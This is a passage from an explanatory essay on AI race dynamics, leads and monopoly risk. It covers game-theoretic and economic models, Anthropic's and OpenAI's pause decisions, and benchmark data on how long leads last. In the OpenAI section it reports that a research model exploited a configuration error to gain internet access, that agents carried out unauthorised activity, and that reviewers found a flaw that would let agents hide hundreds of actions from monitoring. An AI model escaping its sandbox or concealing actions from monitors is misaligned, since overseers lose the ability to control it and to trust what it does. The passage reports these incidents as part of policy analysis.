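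Participants in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, questioned two of these simplifications. One pointed out that a laboratory can change its safety effort over time, and might increase it greatly if its leaders came to believe their current work could end in extinction. Another argued that developers need some control over their programs to make them useful at all. If so, some safety work also improves performance, and competition would encourage it.

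Another participant concluded that people should "hope for a monopoly on AI", because merging teams reduces both their number and their enmity. This follows if the only aim is to prevent a disaster in the model. But the model does not include how a monopolist would treat everyone else afterwards, so it cannot be used to judge whether the extra safety would be worth the concentration of power.

The percentages follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts. More generally, a leader can use only part of its advantage for safety before a rival finds it worthwhile to overtake.

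### When a rival that is behind is more dangerous

A longer lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels can use the technology without risk. Deploying a more powerful version sooner improves a state's chance of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that harms both.

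In one example, a state that is behind has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it tries the best AI it can build. If it caught up first, it could deploy an equally powerful AI with a 1% risk. A state desperate to win may not wait. Its rival may then take more risks too, to end the race before the lagging state causes a disaster.

This happens only if the two states are very hostile and the follower has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already has. According to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is less hostile or less capable does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. In that case, a close race is more dangerous, as Bostrom feared. The risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that it gives up.

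Stafford and colleagues found that greater enmity never reduced the risk in their model. They recommended considering ways to build trust before trying to narrow or widen the gap between rivals. This matters for monopoly because a follower who expects the leader to take everything has good reason to be desperate. A long lead may give a careful developer time to pause, but it may also push a capable rival to take desperate risks, unless the leader can convince the rival that losing would be tolerable.

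They also found that a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with relatively low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk, but never deploy them if the risk is above about 20%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, although a large enough reduction would make it safer.

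### Weighing survival against monopoly

A simple calculation shows how someone could accept these dangers and still favour a close race. Let s now stand for the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe, and m for the chance that, if it is avoided, a small group monopolises the benefits. If that group would share nothing, and everyone would benefit when there is neither a catastrophe nor a monopoly, an existing person's chance of benefiting is s(1 − m). The values below are invented.

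| Race | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, s | Chance of monopoly, m | Chance of sharing, s(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Close | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The person has a better chance of sharing in the benefits of AI in the close race, although the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 30%. They would prefer the close race as long as that risk stayed below 55%. A person who cares mainly about humanity's survival would prefer the loose race, because the chance of survival is 90% rather than 70%.

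The calculation treats being shut out as no better than being dead, which is too pessimistic for anyone who could go on living a decent life under a monopoly. Let w be the value of life under the monopolist, as a fraction of the value of sharing fully. The expected value of a race is then:

s(1 − m + mw)

| Value under a monopolist, w | Loose race | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
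| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, the loose race is better for the person if life under the monopolist would be worth more than half of a full share (w above 0.5). In a very rich world, a slightly generous monopolist could easily provide that much. But the calculation also assumes that everybody gains when nobody has a monopoly. If only half of all people did, the threshold for an average person would fall to 0.25.

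The formula also applies to the time-neutral view if w stands for the value of the whole future under a monopolist. On these numbers, someone with that view should prefer the close race if they expect a monopoly to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. A permanent tyranny might do that, and it would count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definition. Whether the close race is better therefore depends on how much it reduces safety and how bad the likely monopolist would be.

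### Why Bostrom judged the net effect negative

Bostrom gave the most weight to losing the ability to slow down, which he thought could directly increase existential risk, whereas the value of preventing capture by a small group depended on who would be in that group. He also saw a drawback in the smaller chance of a singleton, and so of global coordination. He called his conclusions tentative and allowed for the person-affecting view in footnote 23.

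Openness might offset some of this loss of safety. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get more objective feedback on its performance. Outside researchers with access to the system could correct their mistakes. But a race can be close without giving outsiders this access. If laboratories draw level by hiring each other's staff while keeping their methods secret, they lose the time to pause and gain no outside scrutiny.

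Slowing down can also serve the interests of people alive today. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so nearly 0.5% would die during a six-month pause, before the benefits arrived. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a pause that reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point would save more existing lives than the delay lost. People alive today may therefore want several competitors, to prevent a monopoly, and also want those competitors to be able to stop.

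### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause, for reasons close to Bostrom's. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* described a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

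Anthropic's new policy makes its promises to delay depend on the state of the race. They cover models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise requires a delay if the race is close and one rival is careless, which is the case Bostrom worried about.

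The change was smaller in practice than it looked. Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only extreme emergencies. From 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

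In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also saw a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have persuaded governments to act, but on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the July 2026 version of the policy still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

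This is good evidence that at least one leading developer thinks about its lead the way Bostrom expected. It is weaker evidence of what that developer would do in a crisis, because a company can cite competition to excuse a decision it wanted to make anyway. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI did pause later that year, though its competitors had not promised to do the same. In September 2026 one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October and announced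 this on 23 October.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a pause about 6% as long as the six months in Bostrom's example. If a follower has the same chance of catching up each day while it is behind, and the mean lead is two months, it has about a 17% chance of catching up during an eleven-day pause and a 95% chance during a six-month one. A company in a close race would therefore probably keep its lead through a short pause, but OpenAI's decision is not evidence that it could do so through a long one.

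OpenAI also accepted a handicap when it cut off internet access for training, though this probably reduces performance much less than running a system a hundred times slower. The company had strong reasons to act, since it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents after an incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. A developer has an incentive to fix a safety failure that immediately harms its customers and reputation, even if rivals do not stop. It has less incentive to spend months on a danger that may never arise, or that would mostly harm other people.

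The pause did not establish that OpenAI's systems were secure. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

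## 2019–2026: do small leads shrink or grow?

A close race protects people from monopoly only while it stays close. Two laboratories that are a month apart today might be three years apart by the time AI is powerful enough to give its owner control over others. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how such leads change, mainly in patent races, and writers on AI have developed the question since 2019. Their answers depend on how much of the leader's progress a follower can copy and how much AI progress speeds up further progress.

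### When a slight lead makes the follower give up

In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to finish gets the exclusive right to an invention. The economists Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that even a tiny lead can settle such a race at the start if the firms can watch each other's progress and the follower cannot jump ahead.

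Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth $100 million. Getting it takes ten research steps, each costing $8 million, and neither firm can take more than one step a month. One firm has already taken its first step. This leader will certainly finish, because it has at most $72 million left to spend on a prize of $100 million. The follower would stay one step behind and get nothing, so it does best to quit now and save its $80 million. The leader then has no rival and can work at whatever pace it likes.

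The follower has more reason to continue if it might overtake the leader, for example through a breakthrough the leader doesn't foresee. Fudenberg and his co-authors found that firms then compete hard while they are close, but a follower that is too far behind still gives up. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers added chance to a race of several stages. In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both increase their effort as the gap narrows.

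A close follower has reason to stay in a race because it could still win by chance. If the first of two firms to make ten discoveries wins, and each new discovery is equally likely to come from either, a follower that starts one discovery behind has a 41% chance of winning. If the leader has made five discoveries and the follower none, the follower's chance is 9%. Before research costs, the chance to win a $100 million patent is therefore worth $41 million to the close follower and $9 million to the distant one.

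These results weaken the case for relying on a close race to prevent monopoly. A narrow lead can eliminate competition if progress is predictable, and the leader's greater effort tends to widen its lead if progress is unpredictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite more recent work by Bimpikis and others in which a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up. This makes the race safer but leaves the winner unopposed.

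AI differs from the standard patent race because a company with the second-best system can still sell it, often to customers who would not pay for the best. That company therefore has a reason to keep investing even if it has no hope of finishing first.

### Trading older technology for an end to the race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper for GovAI, models a race of this kind between two states. In each period a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery is useful straight away. At some unknown point a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting gain and the other a lasting loss.

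If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a state that falls far enough behind stops its research, much as a firm abandons a patent race. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the follower continues no matter how far behind it is.

The leader may then prefer to make a deal. Each time it makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, and in return the follower does no research of its own. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. Because the gap stays the same size, the follower can still threaten to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. With cash payments, the gap would in some cases grow until the leader no longer feared the follower and stopped paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the money.

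In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both states prefer the deal only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries and risk losing the race. When Stafford and Trager reduced the cost of losing from four times a state's research spending to an equal amount, the leader refused to share at any distance.

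Such a deal would spread the benefits of ordinary AI, but the leader would be certain to develop transformative AI first and would hold the power that comes from it. The model stops at that point, so it cannot show whether the leader would keep sharing afterwards.

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons complained that the treaty permanently divided the world into haves and have-nots. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in 1968 only after the superpowers had added articles guaranteeing other states a share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. They concede that some scholars don't see the treaty as a trade. Either way, the non-nuclear states that accepted it gave up their claim to the weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs.

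### Kokotajlo's case for dominance in a gradual takeoff

In a 2019 essay published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single project could get far ahead even in a "soft takeoff", where AI advances gradually, which many people who expect gradual progress doubt. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project or AI system would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

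Kokotajlo began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because iron-hulled steamships had arrived, and those ships were obsolete about a decade later. He inferred that a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. If it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough.

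A project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, the leader makes another 50 that it keeps secret, and its nearest rival makes 40 that it also keeps secret. Both can use the published discoveries. The leader produces less than 5% of all discoveries, but it has access to more of them than anyone else, and its advantage over the rival grows by ten discoveries a year.

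Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak more slowly than in the past, relative to the speed of progress. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite laws against it, but they had decades to do it and an entire economy to steal from. An AI company is one organisation and may need to keep its secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also did not think a leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had run at a loss for years on its parent company's money.

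The argument is weakest where it moves from countries to companies. The 30-year figure comes from wars between states that already had large armies and industries, and a small company with technology from 30 years in the future would have neither. Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo had borrowed, accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, helped by superior technology, rather than fighting it.

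### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused the gap in private ideas between two projects with the time the follower needs to catch up. The gap in ideas can grow while the catch-up time stays the same or falls.

He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases because the car in front is always going faster, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second car sets off and 76.5 metres apart seven seconds later. Similarly, if two AI projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas,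 but its lead in time stays the same.

In practice a project gets most of its ideas from other people. Kokotajlo considered a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research, which helps its rival equally.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and its rival gains about 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. Progress then becomes ten times faster. Over the next year the leader gains 1,000 ideas, of which 900 are public and 100 its own, while the rival gains the same 900 and finds 90 itself. The leader is now 110 ideas ahead, up from 100. But the rival is gaining 990 ideas a year, so the lead has shrunk from one year to about six weeks.

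This undermines the original argument, in which Kokotajlo had assumed that faster progress would shrink the lead a project needs but not the lead it has. For example, a project might be three years ahead when dominance requires a thirty-year lead. If progress became ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and he had assumed that the project would still have one. But if nearly all new ideas are public, its lead shrinks to about four months, still only a tenth of what it needs. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

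Several things could still lengthen the lead. A company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, gets more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. One commenter on the review suggested that leaks and espionage depend on people, and so might not speed up as much as technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but could not tell whether it would be enough. He still thought a company might reach a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

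His correction therefore supports the view that a close race tends to stay close if most progress is public or at least easy to copy. If the leading laboratories all stop publishing, each will have to rely on its own research.

### Growth that is faster than exponential

In Bostrom's growth model from 2014, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger if growth is faster than exponential.

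Under ordinary exponential growth, a laboratory that stays six months ahead keeps the same relative lead. If capability doubles every year, it is always 1.41 times as capable as its follower. If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so six months contain more and more doublings and the relative lead grows.

A standard example is hyperbolic growth, in which capability is inversely proportional to the time r left before some future date. A follower that is a time L behind has r + L left, so:

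leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 1 + L/r

| Time left, r | Advantage of a leader six months ahead |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1-fold |
| 1 year | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | 3-fold |
| 1 month | 7-fold |

Like Bostrom's model, the formula ends in infinite capability, so real growth must leave this path at some point.

This argument and Kokotajlo's correction are compatible. The table assumes that the follower remains six months behind. To keep the leader's advantage at 1.1-fold as the time left falls from five years to one, the follower would have to cut its delay from six months to about five weeks. It might manage that if it could copy most of the leader's discoveries, but not if an AI system in the leader's data centre made most of them and nobody outside saw them.

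### RAND's model of three gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, combines these forces in one mathematical model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance within a relevant period. He contrasts this with a first-mover advantage, which is temporary.

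The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power supply it runs on. The gaps are natural logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

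Three equations give the yearly change in each gap, which a dash marks here:

Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's advantages, which fade after a while. Δy is the gap in income per person, which depends on technology, deployment and capital. The other symbols describe how each gap affects itself and the others.

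| Symbol | Meaning | Values simulated |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
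| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means the follower closes the gap by copying, hiring and investing, if nothing else affects it. If λx were −0.14, half of any technology gap would disappear in five years. A positive λx means the bloc with better AI uses it to improve its AI faster, which Sytsma likens to an intelligence explosion.

### The threshold between fading and growing

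Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. The two can still keep each other open. Better technology leads more businesses to use the leader's AI, their use generates data and experience, and these improve the technology again. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It widens the lead when:

βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps.

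Suppose λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.2. Once the temporary advantages have faded, the deployment gap, Δz, settles where the push from better technology, ρΔx, equals the pull towards equality, 0.2Δz, so Δz = ρΔx/0.2. Through β, this adds βρΔx/0.2 to the growth of the technology gap, Δx, which also loses 0.15Δx. The technology gap therefore grows only if βρ is above the threshold of 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03.

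If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, their product is 0.02 and the lead slowly fades. Solving the equations shows that the gaps eventually shrink by about 3% a year, halving every 22 years. If β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.3, the product is 0.06 and the lead slowly grows, with the gaps eventually widening by about 7% a year and doubling roughly every ten years. Even a lead that fades at 3% a year could last long enough for its owner to do a great deal with it.

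If λx is positive, the right side of the condition is negative, so any flywheel, however weak, is enough, and the technology gap would widen even without one.

### Hardware as a brake and as a moat

The flywheel slows down when the leader runs short of chips or electricity, since it can't learn from systems that it has no means of running. The lead then depends on how quickly the leader turns its extra income into hardware. If investment responds quickly to productivity, Sytsma finds that the gap widens when:

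βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

Two of his illustrative scenarios fall on opposite sides of this line. In one, which he calls a stable gap, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05, and λx and λh are both −0.15. The left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead slowly fades. Without the hardware shortage, the flywheel would have widened the lead, because ρ is 0.4 and βρ is far above the flywheel's threshold.

In the other case, β is 0.9, μ is 0.1, and λx and λh are −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The leader earns more, builds more data centres, learns more from running them, and then earns still more. The follower would need similar data centres to catch up but has less income to build them with. So a bottleneck that slows everybody at first can end up protecting the leader.

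### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He gave the leader a temporary advantage of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and simulated 20 years in each run. In half of the runs investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half it responded slowly. He separately counted the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's.

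| Initial advantage | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
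| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of runs, and the length of the initial advantage had almost no effect on this. But extending the advantage from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62% with fast investment, and from 39% to 58% with slow investment.

The constant fifth is not very surprising, because in equations of this form the values of λ, β, ρ and μ determine whether a gap grows, while its starting size affects only how soon it becomes large. Many of the growing leads also remained small. In the runs that diverged without the gap reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

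The table also doesn't mean that a decisive advantage has an 80% chance of occurring, because the result depends on the range of λx that Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and nearly all of those had to diverge. The upper limit assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times faster, that only the leader can do it, that half of that progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays out of the follower's reach. If rivals copied more than this, fewer runs should diverge.

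The runs that reached a 100-fold gap show how much depends on λx:

| What drove the 100-fold gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology (λx above zero) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment flywheel alone | 2 | under 1% |

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and nearly four-fifths of them reached a 100-fold gap. About one in twenty of the other 1,500 or so did. Sytsma's claim that dominance does not require an intelligence explosion is correct within the model, but without one, extreme dominance was rare and came later. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average.

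### Whether the follower can still respond

Sytsma then tested two policy packages that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its construction of new hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of runs in which each package prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

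| Policy | Strength | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked well against a lead that came from reinvestment but poorly against one that came from self-improving technology. When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap in the second case, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial at the earliest point Sytsma tested prevented about a quarter of these gaps.

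The policies failed partly because they were small. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5 in the simulation. In most runs the policy therefore left λx above zero, and the technology gap remained self-reinforcing. A policy that made the leader's methods much easier to copy might work better, though Sytsma did not test one. The encouraging figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

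### What the model leaves out

Sytsma presents his results as a study of mechanisms, not a forecast. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and always does what its owners intend, so the model excludes accidents that a hurried race might cause. He shows that a decisive advantage remains possible if AI and human labour are imperfect substitutes, although its timing would probably change.

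The model also holds every λ constant, though a follower may find more to copy when it is far behind, and the leader's neighbours may ally against it. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large but finite size. The follower in his model also never gives up, whereas the losing firm in a patent race does. If the follower cut its investment once it saw that it could not win, the gap would widen faster.

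Most importantly for the question of monopoly, the model's two competitors are whole economies, and it does not cover how gains are distributed inside each one. One bloc could become a hundred times richer than the other, with the gains shared among a billion citizens or kept by a few shareholders. Sytsma adds that a decisive economic advantage gives a bloc the capacity to dominate but not necessarily the intention, and that turning wealth into military or political control depends on institutions and deterrence.

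The same equations could describe two companies in one city, but with different values. Staff move between neighbouring companies and take what they know with them, which should make λx more negative than it is between rival states that guard their secrets. A company's lead over its local competitors may therefore shrink even while their country's lead over other countries grows.

### What a shorter starting lead would change

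Below Sytsma's threshold, a lead of any size fades, so a closer start only brings equality sooner. Above it, a smaller initial lead delays dominance but does not prevent it.

Suppose, for example, that the logarithm of the income gap grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Each halving of its starting value then gives the follower about 3.5 more years (ln(2)/0.2) before the gap reaches a given size.

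| Leader's income advantage at the start | Years until it is 5 times richer | Years until it is 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| 10.5% | 13.9 | 19.2 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 22.6 |

The last row also helps explain the simulation results. A leader that starts 5% ahead needs more than 20 years to become 100 times richer, so a 20-year simulation would count it as never reaching that point. Some of the apparent benefit of a shorter initial advantage is probably that the leader takes longer than 20 years to reach it.

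In 3.5 years, the follower could build data centres, negotiate a treaty or pass a tax. But it has to use the time to change the conditions that make the lead grow. Above the threshold, even perfect equality would not last, because the first lucky breakthrough on either side would make the two diverge again.

Openness has two effects. Publishing a method once removes part of the leader's current advantage, but this only delays the outcome if βρ is above the threshold. Publishing continually also makes it easier to catch up, which lowers λx. In the earlier example, λx was −0.15, so a technology gap left alone would halve in 4.6 years, and a βρ of 0.06 was enough to widen it. If constant publication reduced that half-life to two years, λx would be about −0.35 and the threshold would rise to 0.07. A βρ of 0.06 would then be too small, and the lead would fade. Bostrom's argument for openness is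 therefore stronger if developers keep publishing until the end of the race, although he and OpenAI's founders thought that was when developers were most likely to stop.

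## 2023–2026: how close the race has been and who has gained

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it stayed ahead of every other publicly scored language model for almost a year. By 2026, a rival usually matched the leader within two or three months. Customers got cheaper systems, while much of what they and investors spent went to the few companies that supply chips and data centres.

### How long each leader stayed ahead

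Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a standard test, such as a set of programming or mathematics problems. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from developers or the people who made the benchmarks. A model takes the lead if it scores higher than every earlier model.

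By this measure GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days.

These figures count models, not companies, and a company often replaces its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and together the two models kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days in a row. The table therefore shows how long each leader's nearest rival took to match it, based on Epoch AI's scores.

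| Leading model and release date | Score | First rival model to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI), 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
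| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | None by mid-June 2026 | Over 50 |

The completed leads lasted from about three weeks to three and a half months, and typically a little over two months. Leads this short would protect people well if the leader needed six months to secure its position, but poorly if it needed only two weeks.

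Some score differences are too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0, which is 0.3 points lower, but each score is uncertain by several points. The scores also change a little whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index. In its May 2026 figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, enough to have led for two weeks in February and March, but in the June figures it scored 155.1 and had never led.

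WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as neck-and-neck, and their June scores were about level. The highest-scoring models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI were 6 to 12 points behind them. For comparison, about 8 points separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later.

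### How far behind open-weight models are

Most leading companies let customers use their models only through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. If open-weight models are close behind the leading models, people outside the leading companies soon have similar capabilities that no company can withdraw.

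The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day of that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated every score many times using random samples of the benchmark results. They treated the open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

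This test favours the follower, because a model that wins 60 of 1,000 recalculations counts as level even though it is probably weaker. When the researchers required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight developers do not seem to be closing the gap.

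A four-month lag also does not mean that followers will reach the leader's present level in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures lags on another index, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. By then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models reached 51, and open-weight developers may need longer than that to reach 60.

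Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may focus more on improving public benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that these models were about seven months behind on a less familiar test, which asks models to reason about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

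Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the gap between the US and China has been wider than the gap between the top companies. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every leading model had been American, and Chinese models had lagged by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The wider national gap fits the idea that methods spread faster between neighbouring companies than between rival states, though unequal access to chips could also explain it.

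### Skill at breaking into computers

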